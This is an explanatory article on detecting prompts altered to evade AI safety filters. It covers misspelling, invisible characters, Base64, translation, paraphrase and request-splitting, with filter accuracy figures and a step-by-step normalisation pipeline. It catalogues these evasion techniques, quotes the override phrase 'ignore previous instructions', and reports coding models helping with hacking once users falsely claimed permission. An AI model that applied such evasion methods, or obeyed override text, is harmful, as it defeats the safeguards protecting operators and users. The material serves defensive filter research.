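# Mutation detection: recognising content altered to evade safety filters

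## Input filters and the ways content is altered to pass them

Mutation detection is the task of recognising a request to an AI model after its sender has changed its form to get it past a safety filter. The sender may misspell words, insert invisible characters, or encode, translate or reword the text without changing what is being requested. A filter built around the original form lets the altered version through, and the model behind the filter can often still interpret it. Spam filters and virus scanners have had to handle disguised content for decades, but language models can interpret far more kinds of disguise than a mail program can, including ordinary sentences that use different words.

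A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text from an attacker that overrides the instructions of an application or its user, which is possible because the model does not reliably separate instructions from material it should only process. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) draw this distinction in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a survey of prompt-injection research. For example, a sentence in an incoming email that makes a translation tool write computer code is a prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the application's rules. Attackers disguise both in much the same ways, so research on either is relevant to what a filter has to recognise.

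### One request, from the user to the model and back

Suppose a customer asks a delivery firm's chat assistant, "Has my parcel left the depot?" The firm's software turns the message into the model's input, usually by adding standing instructions and perhaps the customer's order record. In *JAILGUARD*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) divide such systems into three stages: processing the input, querying the model, and using the reply, for instance to display it or to send an email. They place their detector just before the query. An input filter sits at this point and checks the content before the model answers, then lets it through or blocks it.

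If the filter lets the parcel question through, the target model (the model the filter protects) answers or refuses. Many systems then check the answer before the customer sees it. If the filter blocks the question, the target model never receives it and the customer gets a standard refusal. The early check matters most when the model can take actions as well as write text. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents a filter from Ant Group's AI Security Lab for models that run code and use tools, treats the request check as the main defence and the answer check as a backup, because an action such as deleting a file may be impossible to undo.

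A keyword list is the filter that needs the least computation. A program searches the message for stored words or phrases and blocks it if any match. The program doesn't consider meaning, so it can make mistakes. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, used a list of 14 phrases to count how often a model refused to answer. The list marked three replies to harmless questions as refusals, including a good answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

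A guard model is a classifier, often itself a language model, that developers train on examples labelled harmful or harmless and use as a filter. Because it learns from examples, it can respond to combinations of words that no one put on a list. Meta's Llama Guard is an early and widely used guard model. *guardscope* (2026), a study of the controls around AI agents, discusses it alongside toolkits such as NeMo Guardrails, which let a developer specify the sequence of checks to run before and after each call to the model. A deployment may combine several of these parts. A guard model checks every message while a user waits, which limits how much processing it can do. The Ant Group filter therefore has two modes. One writes out its reasoning for later audits. The other attaches small classifiers to the same model and returns a result in about 50 milliseconds.

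Many guard models return a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks anything that scores at or above a threshold set by the operator. Commercial filters let customers adjust this threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that apply while a model is running, describes Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails as a paid layer with harm categories and adjustable thresholds. OpenAI's Moderation API is a free, separate service that developers can call before or after the main request.

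A threshold is hard to choose because some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, the question "How do I best choke an opponent in Judo?" scored 0.88, while a question that the test set labels unsafe scored 0.47, so no single threshold classifies both correctly.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

In the same test, Cognetti and Krishnamachari ran 970 prompts, 720 labelled harmful and 250 labelled harmless. The filter was Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for whatever judgment a developer specifies, and the target was a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. With the threshold at 0.5, Jev sorted the prompts as follows:

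| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 698 | 22 | 720 |
| Harmless prompts | 24 | 226 | 250 |

Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the filter catches (698 of 720, or 96.9%). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful (698 of 722, or 96.7%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the filter flags (24 of 250, or 9.6%).

Precision can mislead because it depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the filter. Three quarters of the prompts in this test were harmful. If only 1,000 of 100,000 requests were harmful, a filter with the same recall and false positive rate would catch 969 of them but also block 9,504 harmless requests, and precision would drop to about 9%. The false positive rate would probably be lower on real traffic, since the test's 250 harmless prompts come from XSTest, a collection written to sound dangerous.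 But even at a rate of 1%, about half of the blocked requests in this example would be harmless. A method that catches more altered content can therefore still be unusable, because it also blocks a very large number of people who altered nothing.

Raising the filter's threshold leaves fewer harmless prompts unanswered but lets more harmful ones get an answer. At 0.5, counting refusals by the target model as well as blocks by the filter, 10.8% of the harmless prompts went unanswered and 2.4% of the harmful ones got an answer. At 0.765, the figures were 4.0% and 4.6%. The harmful prompts came from two collections, and the share answered from the harder one rose from 7.5% to 14.5%. A threshold tuned on one set of prompts also doesn't reliably work as well on new ones. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned it on 60% of the data so that at most 10% of harmless prompts went unanswered, but the rate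 on the remaining 40% was 14%.

Whether the model answers a prompt is also a rough measure of harm. In one of the two papers, 40 randomly chosen answers from the unfiltered model to harmful prompts were checked by hand, and 34 contained harmful content.

All of these prompts were in plain English. The easier collection had an average score of 0.98, far above any threshold an operator would choose. A sender who alters such a prompt is trying to lower its score below the threshold while leaving the target model able to act on the text.

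### Alteration and perturbation

Researchers use "mutation" for two different things. Damianakis and Psounis use it for new versions of an attack, made by an attacker, or a tester acting as one, who changes the wording but keeps the purpose. They give the example of "surface mutations such as paraphrase". Zhang and colleagues use it for a step in the defence. Their detector makes several slightly changed copies of an incoming message, using small programs they call mutators, and compares the target model's answers to the copies. They built 18 mutators for text and images.

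A sender may change a request to hide what it asks for, and a defender may change the same request to expose it. Here, "alteration" means the sender's change and "perturbation" means the defender's. The two can look identical. For example, the misplaced space in "par cel" is an alteration if the sender added it and a perturbation if the filter did.

### The families of alteration

Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 earlier schemes for classifying these changes, with 1,488 categories between them, and found that hardly any two divided the subject the same way. Their own taxonomy, PIAtlas, classifies attacks by which part of the text the attacker changes while the request stays fixed. The six classes are the instruction itself, the apparent source of the text, its legibility, the reason it gives for complying, the situation it sets up, and the form it demands of the response. These classes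 contain 34 techniques and 131 finer forms. Damianakis and Psounis call the number six a working approximation, open to revision if someone finds an attack that works through a seventh part, though they needed no seventh class to cover the 1,488 older categories.

Most of the alterations described below belong to the class that concerns legibility, which they call obfuscation. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar group among its seven families of jailbreak, and within that group it distinguishes between distorting letters, breaking up words, and rewriting. The delivery notice "Your parcel arrives at noon" can illustrate each kind of alteration.

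The simplest alterations change characters or spacing. "Y0ur p4rcel arr1ves at n00n" replaces letters with digits, and "Your par cel arri ves at noon" adds spaces within words. Both keep the original words in order, but a program that searches for "parcel" finds it in neither. Some substitutions are invisible because the two characters look identical. The Cyrillic alphabet, for example, has a letter that looks exactly like the Latin "a" but has a different code, so a program that compares codes treats a word containing it as a different word.

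Text can also be altered with invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that gives every character its code, includes some characters with no visible shape, several of which have legitimate uses, such as marking where a long word may break at the end of a line. With one of them between each pair of adjacent letters in "parcel", a person still sees six letters, but a program counts eleven characters. PIAtlas also records messages made entirely of invisible characters. A human reviewer sees only blank space, but the text still reaches the model.

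Encodings and ciphers may change every character, but they follow a fixed, reversible rule, so anyone who knows the rule can recover the original exactly. For example, "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=" in Base64, the scheme that email software uses to carry attachments, and "uryyb" when each letter moves thirteen places along the alphabet. Language models can often decode the common schemes without a separate tool, although heavily disguised text may also make their answers worse.

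These changes to characters, spacing and encoding are all surface obfuscation, because the original wording can still be recovered. So is a change of script alone, such as writing the Greek greeting "Καλημέρα" in Latin letters as "Kalimera". Translation into another language keeps the message but may lose the original wording. In German, the delivery notice becomes "Ihr Paket kommt um zwölf Uhr an", and translating that back into English may not produce the same words. *SingGuard-NSFA* treats language as a gap that attackers already use, because most safety training data is in English, so its test collection covers 133 languages.

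Paraphrase says the same thing in different words, as in "Your order will be at the door around midday." The original words "parcel", "arrives" and "noon" are gone, every character is ordinary, and no rule can recover the original sentence. PIAtlas lists synonyms, softer terms, slang, technical jargon and verse among the forms of paraphrase. Indirect wording is similar, but it leaves the listener to infer the meaning, as in "You may want to be home at lunchtime if you are waiting for something." Damianakis and Psounis classify some indirect wording as a change to the instruction, reasoning that recasting a command as a statement of fact changes its grammatical form as well as its vocabulary. Paraphrase and indirect wording are difficult for a filter for the same reason, which is that both look like ordinary sentences.

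A sender can also split a request into pieces. For example, the notice "Your parcel arrives at noon" can be sent as three text messages, "Your parcel", "arrives" and "at noon", none of which contains the whole notice. The pieces may also be in different places within one message, with a hint about how to join them, or spread across a conversation in which each turn may be a sensible question on its own. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students try to misuse an Italian language model and collected 1,364 conversations, with an average of nearly three adversarial messages in each. They point out that the intent in such conversations may become explicit only late. A filter that checks one message at a time therefore has little evidence of that intent, and some developers openly accept this limit. The Ant Group filter covers only risks that are evident in a single message, which keeps it fast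 and easy to deploy.

Finally, the text may arrive inside an image. The wording need not change, because a filter that accepts only text receives nothing to check. PIAtlas counts the use of an image as delivery and classifies the words in it as if someone had typed them.

The families differ a good deal in who can still read the result.

| Alteration | A person | A simple program | The target model |
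|---|---|---|---|
| Changed characters and spacing | Yes, with little effort | Not by exact matching | Usually |
| Invisible characters | Sees normal text, or nothing if the whole message is invisible | Not by exact matching | Often |
| Encodings and ciphers | Rarely without a tool | Yes, given the right rule | Often, for common schemes |
| Another language or script | Only with knowledge of it | Not with a list in one language | Usually, for widely used languages |
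| Paraphrase and indirect wording | Yes | No | Yes |
| A request in pieces | Yes, with all the pieces in view | Not one piece at a time | Yes, if it receives all the pieces |
| Text in an image | Yes, unless it is too faint | Only with text recognition | Yes, if it accepts images |

In nearly every row, the target model can read the text but a simple program cannot, which makes the defender's job difficult. Encodings are the exception, because a simple program with the right rule may do better than a person. Paraphrase is the opposite extreme, since any person can read it and no simple program can.

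Attackers also combine alterations with other techniques. In the part of the PIAtlas data that comes from research benchmarks, 252 attacks used obfuscation, and all but 4 of them combined it with something else, usually a direct instruction to the model.

### How often people alter content

The largest collection of evidence is the corpus that Damianakis and Psounis published with PIAtlas in October 2026. They merged twenty public datasets of prompt injections and removed exact duplicates, which left 444,498 attack instructions. About 94% of these are entries from public hacking contests, where most attempts fail and some entries are not attacks at all. Entries that differ by a single space count as distinct, so the total counts different strings and is a poor measure of how many different ideas are behind them. The researchers sorted only 8,663 of the records by construction. A language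 model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned the labels, and one of the researchers independently labelled 300 records as a check.

Among the sorted records, obfuscation was far more common in contest attacks than in research benchmarks. It appeared in 5% of 4,663 attack templates from thirteen research benchmarks and in 69% of 4,000 templates from a contest called LLMail-Inject. Correcting for labelling errors with the hand-checked sample changes the shares to about 5% and 63%.

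The contest differed in having a live defence. Entrants tried to mislead a simulated email assistant behind several protections, including trained classifiers, and could revise their attempts when these failed. This made them adaptive attackers, who work out how a defence behaves and design alterations to get past it. The benchmark templates, by contrast, reflect what researchers chose to write down, so a filter that scores well on them has been tested against fairly little of what a persistent opponent would send.

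It is hard to say how far the 69% applies beyond this contest, because it comes from one competition about one kind of application, and the sample over-represents entries that triggered the assistant's email function. PIAtlas's obfuscation category also differs from the families above. It includes irrelevant padding and meaningless strings of characters, but leaves out text in images and some indirect wording. The corpus excludes collections made only of jailbreaks. Damianakis and Psounis warn that the shares describe public datasets, not the real world.

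Their thirteen real cases, all publicly disclosed prompt injections from 2024 to 2026, look quite different. One used obfuscation, or two if a documented variant counts. All contained direct or indirect instructions, and the ingenuity often lay in where the attacker placed the text. Most of the incidents targeted assistants with access to tools and private data, and there are too few to support a percentage.

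On 4 August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, published an analysis of prompt logs from the machines of people who had used AI coding tools for hacking and fraud. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time, users simply claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Others said they owned the equipment, or described the work as a security contest or a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Some wrote blanket permissions into files that the model read in every session.

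None of that is alteration, because a claim of permission leaves the request in plain view and adds a reason to comply. PIAtlas would class it as social engineering. A detector that undid every disguised character would have found little to undo in these logs. Two of the other tactics that Talos describes do fall within the families above. Some users spread a task over several sessions and files, and one group used neutral verbs instead of openly hostile ones. Both are among the hardest alterations to recognise, because each message reads as normal work.

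According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Talos had the logs because their owners exposed them online by mistake, so the sample is biased towards careless people, and careful ones may behave differently. Talos does not give the number of logs or the share that used each tactic, nor does it separate refusals by the model from blocks by an outside filter. The subject matter also biases the sample, because a claim of permission is more plausible in security work than it would be for most other harmful requests. Honest security researchers make the same requests as intruders and give the same reasons, and as Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios, the models "have to actually support people that do vulnerability research for a living".

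The contest entrants faced defences that stopped plain attacks, while most of the people in the Talos logs got what they wanted by asking directly. The two groups differed in many other ways, but this difference would explain much of the gap if people disguise a request mainly when the plain version fails. In that case, the amount of altered content in a filter's logs depends partly on how strict the filter already is, and an operator who finds almost none today may find more after tightening the threshold.

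## Why fixed patterns miss altered content

A static filter applies rules written in advance and gives the same text the same verdict until someone edits the rules. The strictest rule is an exact hash match. A hash function turns a text or file of any length into a short code, which the filter compares with the codes of items it should block. Identical messages always have the same code, but one extra full stop changes it completely. A word list is looser, because it ignores everything in a message except the listed words. A regular expression is looser still, because a single expression can describe a whole set of strings. For example, c(a|4)sino matches both "casino" and "c4sino".

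Suppose a mail provider wants to block adverts for a casino. It stores the hash of the first message below, puts "casino" on a word list, and adds that regular expression.

| Message | Hash | Word list | Regular expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit our casino tonight | Match | Match | Match |
| Visit our casino tonight! | No match | Match | Match |
| Visit our c4sino tonight | No match | No match | Match |
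| Come and play roulette with us this evening | No match | No match | No match |
| The old casino is now a library | No match | Match | Match |

None of the rules match the roulette advert, but two of them match the harmless library message. The rules only check which characters a message contains, so they cannot determine what its sender wants.

Spammers learned early to defeat filters based on hashes. In *A Plan for Spam*, an essay on filtering email, Graham (2002) expected them to respond to such filters by assembling each message from interchangeable phrases. In another essay, Graham explains that spammers add random junk to many subject lines to give every copy of a message a different hash.

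### How many spellings one rule can cover

If each of the six letters in "casino" has three look-alikes, each position has four possible characters, which gives 4^6 = 4,096 spellings. If the sender can also put an invisible character in any of the five gaps between letters, each spelling has 2^5 = 32 versions, for a total of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072.

A word list would need 131,072 entries to cover every spelling, but one regular expression of under a hundred characters can match them all, because it only has to list the four characters allowed in each position and mark the invisible ones as optional. If it allows any number of invisible characters in a gap, it matches infinitely many spellings and is hardly any longer. Very large numbers of variants are therefore less alarming than they look. Help Net Security's *Sophos Report Reveals Words That Spammers Most Commonly Try To Disguise* reports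 that one commercial spam filter recognised more than 5.6 billion disguised forms of "Viagra".

Brian Hayes, in American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (2007), examined a website's claim that "Viagra" has about 6 × 10^20 spellings. Look-alike characters alone give 62,424 spellings, and the rest come from allowing any of 192 characters at seven points before, between and after the letters. Hayes objected that most of the results are unreadable and put the number of readable spellings at a million or more. But he found only 113 spellings in about 10,000 spam messages, and the plain spelling was by far the most common in his three-year collection of 88,324 messages. The data come from one man's inbox, but they suggest that spammers used a tiny fraction of the available spellings.

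A regular expression covers only the changes its author thought of. A doubled letter or an unlisted look-alike character gets past it until somebody notices it and adds it to the pattern. Sharma and Lewis describe a similar lag in filters that learn from the words in spam, because their vocabulary needs frequent updates as new disguises appear (*Exploiting spammers' tactics of obfuscations for better corporate level spam filtering*).

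Someone can list the look-alikes of a letter, at least roughly, but nobody can list every way to paraphrase a sentence. If a sentence has ten replaceable words and three synonyms for each, it has 4^10 = 1,048,576 versions, and a regular expression could in principle match them all. But the sender can also reorder the sentence, split it in two, or describe the thing without using any of the listed words. A casino can be "the place by the harbour with the roulette tables" or "somewhere to put a few chips on red". The words in a paraphrase also have innocent uses, so a rule that blocked "chips" and "red" would mostly block messages about food.

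A model divides text into tokens, which are words and pieces of words. Damianakis and Psounis, whose survey supplied the classes of alteration above, point out that with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 50-token message has about 10^250 possible forms. Nearly all of these are gibberish, so far fewer would work as attacks. Damianakis and Psounis expect the effective ones to follow a fairly small number of strategies, which survive when an attacker changes the topic and much of the wording. If they are right, a detector could learn the strategies that altered attacks share, but it couldn't rely on a shared string of characters.

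### Spam rules and banned hashtags

Users of early spam filters wrote the rules by hand. Hayes describes how a rule might reject any message with "Free softwares!!" in the subject line but miss the next message, offering "Cheap softwares!!"

Graham gave up on such rules after six months. His replacement counted how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones, and used the counts to estimate the probability that a new message was spam. A disguised word can then itself be evidence of spam, since hardly anyone writes "c4sino" in an honest email, but only once the spelling has appeared a few times. Graham gave unfamiliar words a spam probability of 0.4, which slightly favoured treating the message as legitimate, so a new misspelling still removed the evidence that the plain word would have supplied. He reported missing fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000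 and blocking no legitimate ones, though he tested the filter only on his own mail.

Social media platforms had the same problem with hashtags. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016) describes a study of 2.5 million posts from communities that promoted eating disorders. In 2012 Instagram restricted 17 of their tags, removing some from search results and attaching warnings to others. Users largely stopped using the restricted tags and coined hundreds of near-copies, about 40 per tag on average and 107 for one of them. The new tags attracted 15 to 30% more likes and comments than the originals, though this comparison can't prove that the ban caused the extra activity.

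People now call wording altered to evade filters algospeak. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) describes it as a compromise, because it has to escape the platform's software and still make sense to a broad audience. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) had language models look for such expressions in 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts. The models did best when their instructions described the general ways people encode meaning, which a word list cannot capture.

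### Different readings of the same text

A keyword filter can miss a word on its list because the text it checks may differ from what the recipient reads. eWeek described spam with formatting codes between the letters of a word. The filter treated the codes as part of the text, while the mail program displayed only the word.

Fixed patterns miss more altered content when it is written for a language model. Spam and algospeak have to remain readable to people, which limits how much they can be altered, but a request in Base64 only has to be readable to the model.

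A model also doesn't need an exact match to recognise a word. A common word such as "casino" may be one token, while "c4sino" may become several, but the model interprets each token in context, and the rest of the sentence usually makes the word clear. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested how well models handle unusual token divisions by giving them ordinary text split into single characters. Models that had been through only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, could not produce sensible output. Their best scores were 0.317 for spelling and 0.260 for grammar. Versions with further training to follow instructions did much better, and most of the improvement came from the stage in which developers train the model on example answers. The test left the letters unchanged, so it covers only part of what an alteration does, but it suggests that models acquire some tolerance for broken-up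 text as a side effect of learning to follow instructions.

Misspelling gives similar results. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews research in which earlier language software coped badly with corrupted text, whereas GPT-4, released in 2023, came close to human performance. A weak target model offers some protection because it can't act on a request it can't decipher. This protection shrinks as models improve, while the word list stays the same.

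An operator also can't block everything that looks odd. *TokSuite* (2025), a test of how models handle different ways of splitting text, treats typing errors, missing spaces and letters misread by a scanner as normal user input. Converting text to a standard form before matching, as Unicode normalisation does for some characters, helps filters catch some altered spellings but not paraphrases.

### Broader patterns block more harmless text

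Broadening a rule to catch missed variants can also block more legitimate content. Graham found that the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and flagged only 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The remaining spam was much harder to catch, and each stricter version of the filter blocked more legitimate messages.

A word list can also fail when it is used in a new setting. In October 2020 the Society of Vertebrate Paleontology held its annual meeting online, using software with a ready-made profanity filter. According to VICE's *A Profanity Filter Banned the Word ‘Bone’ at a Paleontology Conference*, participants could not use "bone", "sexual" or "Hell" in early written question sessions. Such a list might be appropriate elsewhere, as Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) points out, but here it blocked a word that participants needed to discuss fossils.

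A larger case followed in 2025, when the Pentagon flagged 26,000 images for removal in a campaign against diversity content. Copp, Baldor and Vineys (2025), in *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge*, found that these included images of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The Daily Beast's *Pete Hegseth Banned Images of ‘Enola Gay’ Plane in DEI Crackdown* reported that some items appeared to have been flagged only because they contained the word "gay".

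Replacing the list with a language model doesn't necessarily fix this. Zhang and colleagues compared their JailGuard detector with one that asked GPT-3.5 whether a prompt was an attack. The GPT-3.5 detector flagged a request for a list of red wines to serve with ribeye steaks, apparently because the user wanted the list to have "bullets". It caught 87.8% of the attacks but let only 62.4% of harmless prompts through. Some purpose-built guard models have a milder form of the same weakness. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), one called Granite flagged 1.77% of harmless prompts with one suspicious-looking word and 10.62% of those with three.

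### Rules measured against trained models

In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, Rai (2026) compared how well regular expressions and several trained detectors found instructions that an attacker had hidden in documents an assistant looks up before answering. One language model wrote the 659 test records, and another checked them.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless records flagged |
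|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 68.8% | 12.9% |
| ProtectAI's injection classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% |
| Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% |
| Rai's own detector | 99.4% | 2.6% |

The rules did worse than ProtectAI's classifier on both measures but better than Llama Guard on both. The comparison is a little unfair to Llama Guard, which was trained to recognise harmful content in general, because injected instructions often look harmless. Rai's detector had the advantage of training on records from the same generator as the test. The generated attacks may also have favoured the rules, because they reuse stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".

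Rai also built 120 pairs of documents that share a sentence, which is legitimate in one and an attack in the other. For example, "Delete all previous output" belongs in a manual for disk software but not in a news report. The regular expressions classified both documents correctly in 17.5% of pairs, ProtectAI's classifier in 54.2%, and Rai's detector, which also takes the user's question into account, in 75.0%. The regular expressions caught none of the 300 passages in an outside collection that mislead an assistant with false facts and contain no instructions, and Rai's detector caught two.

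In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026), hand-written rules caught far fewer prompt injections than trained models did. A set of 75 regular expressions had 99.2% precision but only 14.1% recall. A small trained classifier that scores short runs of characters had 96.0% recall at 88.5% precision, and Prompt Guard 2, a compact language model from Meta, had 44.4% recall at about the same precision. Corll gives all three results for a test set with 248 attacks, but the figures for the rules can't come from that set. The rules would have caught about 35 attacks there, and a single false alarm would have reduced their precision to about 97%. Their figures probably come from a larger collection, so the comparison is approximate.

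The gap between 14% and 69% recall shows how much recall depends on who wrote the rules and the test. Neither study gives separate results for altered text, because Rai's attack categories don't include it and Corll includes an obfuscation category but reports only overall figures. Both studies measure how well rules handle varied attacks in general, and rules would probably do worse on a test made up only of paraphrases.

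### Where fixed rules work well

Corll still keeps regular expressions in the system, and argues that the first check on every request should be fast, predictable and easy to inspect. The rules took under a millisecond per request, against a median of 49 milliseconds for Prompt Guard 2. Regular expressions also cannot follow instructions in the text they check, as a language model used as a filter may. When a rule is wrong, someone can find the cause and fix it, for example by deleting "bone" from a conference's word list. There is no such entry to delete when a guard model misjudges "bullets".

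Rules work best on content with a known format. In *PerceptFence*, Negi and Beshane (2026) tested a rule-based filter that removes private data from a shared screen before an AI assistant processes it. The filter converts text to a standard form, then looks for patterns. It removed 82.8% of altered personal data made up of digits, compared with 18.3% for Presidio, Microsoft's tool for finding personal data. On the other kinds of altered data in the test, the filter removed only 15.4%, compared with 23.8% for Presidio. Negi and Beshane wrote the test cases themselves, which may favour their filter. In a second test, on simulated screens from software support work, the filter removed 91.8% of passwords, keys and personal details. But on types of screen not used during development, it kept only 76.3% of the words needed for the task.

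Hashes suit files that circulate unchanged, such as a known piece of malware, because a match is almost certainly correct. Fixed rules also suit exact commands, because a misspelt command usually does nothing. An operator can also list the commands that an AI agent may run and block all others. Altered versions of a forbidden command are then blocked too, because they aren't on the list either.

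## Restoring the text before checking it

A filter that misses "p4rcel" may catch it if another program first turns it back into "parcel". Normalisation rewrites text into one standard form, so that different spellings of the same word match. The filter can do this on a copy of the message and pass the original to the target model. A normalisation mistake may then cause a wrong verdict, but it doesn't change what the model reads.

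### One question in seven steps

Suppose a customer of the delivery firm sends a harmless question that has been altered in several ways. The table shows the text after each step, with a raised dot in place of each invisible character.

| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| As received | Ｗｉｌｌ my ρar·cel arri ve YXQgbm9vbg== oder erst am Abend? |
| 1. Unicode normalisation (NFKC) | Will my ρar·cel arri ve YXQgbm9vbg== oder erst am Abend? |
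| 2. Replace look-alike letters | Will my par·cel arri ve YXQgbm9vbg== oder erst am Abend? |
| 3. Remove invisible characters | Will my parcel arri ve YXQgbm9vbg== oder erst am Abend? |
| 4. Rejoin split words | Will my parcel arrive YXQgbm9vbg== oder erst am Abend? |
| 5. Decode | Will my parcel arrive at noon oder erst am Abend? |
| 6. Translate | Will my parcel arrive at noon or not until the evening? |
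| 7. Restate | The user wants to know whether a parcel will come at noon or in the evening. |

Unicode often has several characters for what readers see as one letter, such as "W" and the wide "Ｗ" that lines up with Japanese text. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) describes how NFKC (Normalization Form KC) merges them. A program breaks each character into its simplest equivalents, sorts any accents into a fixed order, and recombines letters and accents where a single character exists for the pair. Wide letters become ordinary ones, and the joined "ﬁ" of printed books becomes "f" and "i". Basic English letters, digits and punctuation never change, so NFKC doesn't repair "p4rcel". It also doesn't change the Greek letter "ρ", because it only looks like a "p".

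The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, is a separate standard that covers look-alikes. It includes a table that maps each character to a prototype, a representative shared by all characters that look the same. To compute the "skeleton" of a word, a program separates letters from their accents, deletes invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with its prototype, and separates the accents again. Two words with the same skeleton look alike. For example, "paypal" has the same skeleton as a copy in which both a's are Cyrillic.

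The Consortium warns against using skeletons as normalised text, because they can mix scripts. They are meant for comparison, so a filter can compare the skeleton of each word in a message with the skeletons of the words on its list. If later steps need readable text, the filter can instead replace a look-alike only when the rest of the word is in a different alphabet. The example follows this second rule, changing the "ρ" because "arcel" is Latin. The rule would leave a Greek word untouched, but it also misses a word like "ѕсоре", whose letters are all Cyrillic. A skeleton comparison matches that word with the English "scope".

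Some invisible characters affect spelling, so the third step can't delete them all. One of them stops two letters from joining in Persian. In the Consortium's example, adding it changes a word meaning "names of" into one meaning "a letter". The standard lists the contexts in which a name may include this character, such as between two letters that would otherwise join. Latin letters never meet those conditions, so a program can delete the character from "par·cel" and keep it in Persian.

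A program can rejoin split words by looking up neighbouring fragments in a dictionary. It can join "arri" and "ve", for example, because neither is an English word but "arrive" is. Deciding whether to join fragments is harder when they are words themselves, since "to get her" may or may not be "together".

Decoding also involves some guessing. A run of characters may be Base64 if it uses only that scheme's symbols and its length is a multiple of four, but the word "noon" passes both tests and decodes to meaningless bytes. The program should accept a decoding only if the result is readable. The decoded text may contain further alterations, including another layer of encoding, so the program sends it back to the first step. It should stop after perhaps three rounds, or a sender could keep the filter busy by wrapping a message in hundreds of layers.

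The last two steps usually need a language model. One call translates the message, and another restates the user's request in a plain sentence. These steps can handle changes that no fixed rule can undo, but they are slower and less predictable than the first five.

### Why the order matters

NFKC should come before the look-alike table because the two convert some characters differently. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the software developer paultendo gives the example of "ſ", the long s of eighteenth-century printing. NFKC converts it to "s", the letter it represents, while the look-alike table converts it to "f", the letter it resembles. With NFKC first, "teſt" becomes "test", and in the other order it becomes "teft". The other 30 conflicts involve styled versions of capital I, zero and one.

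Applying the whole look-alike table before decoding would ruin many encoded messages, because Base64 treats capital "I", small "l" and the digit "1" as three different symbols and the table merges them. This is another reason to replace look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets. Invisible characters have to be removed before decoding, since one inside a Base64 string can make a decoder reject it. Translation comes after both removal and decoding, because a translator can do little with "arri ve" or an encoded string.

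The program also has to record what it deletes. If a message consists entirely of invisible characters, the third step leaves an empty copy that any filter would pass, while the target model still receives the original.

### Checking both versions

A filter can check both the original and the restored copy and keep the stricter verdict, so a bad guess during restoration can't hide anything the filter would have caught in the original.

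Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, measured the benefit on shell commands, the typed instructions with which an AI agent controls a computer. AgentTrust has nine rules that rewrite disguised commands. For instance, a command can store the word "hello" under the name "g" and then print whatever "g" contains. One rule replaces the name with the stored word, so the text becomes a plain instruction to print "hello". The rules only edit text, because running an untrusted command could cause the damage the filter is meant to prevent. AgentTrust then checks the original and every rewritten version against 170 safety rules and applies the strictest verdict.

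Yang tested the system on 630 commands, 344 of them dangerous. Without the rewriting rules, it let about 54 of the dangerous commands (15.7%) run, sometimes with a warning. With the rules, it let about 22 (6.4%) run. Overall accuracy rose from 90.3% to 95.4%, or by about 32 commands. This matches the drop in dangerous commands allowed, so the rewriting doesn't seem to have caused a net increase in other errors. It added almost no time to a check that took about 2 milliseconds. The rewriting made no difference on a second set of 300 commands, few of which were disguised.

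These figures probably overstate the system's performance, because Yang added safety rules after seeing which test commands it missed. Yang also gives its overall accuracy on the 630 commands as 96.7% in one place and 95.4% in another. The comparison between the versions with and without rewriting is more reliable, because both used the same safety rules.

Taking the stricter verdict keeps every correct catch and every false alarm from the check on the original text. In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, about half of the blocked requests were harmless at a false positive rate of 1%. If the check on the restored copy wrongly flagged another 1% of harmless requests, the filter would block 1,980 of them, or two thirds of everything it blocked. The real increase should be smaller, because the first five steps leave most ordinary messages unchanged and a filter gives identical texts the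 same verdict. The extra false alarms fall on people whose harmless messages are changed, such as those who write in several scripts or paste in code.

### Encodings the program cannot read

A restoring program can undo only the alterations its developer planned for. Negi and Beshane tested this limit with PerceptFence, their filter for private data on shared screens. They altered passwords, card numbers and similar data in several ways to hide them, and counted a success when a separate program could no longer recover at least 70% of the hidden item in one piece. PerceptFence uses NFKC and a look-alike table, but it has no decoder for Base64 or the other schemes in the lower half of this table. The comparison is again with Microsoft's Presidio.

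| Alteration | Removed by PerceptFence | Removed by Presidio |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 65.0% | 21.2% |
| Wide letters and similar variants | 58.8% | 23.5% |
| Look-alikes and invisible characters together | 54.6% | 29.6% |
| Invisible characters | 52.6% | 39.1% |
| Letters moved thirteen places | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Hexadecimal codes | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| Characters that reverse the text direction | 8.7% | 26.3% |
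| Letters replaced with digits | 0% | 20.0% |
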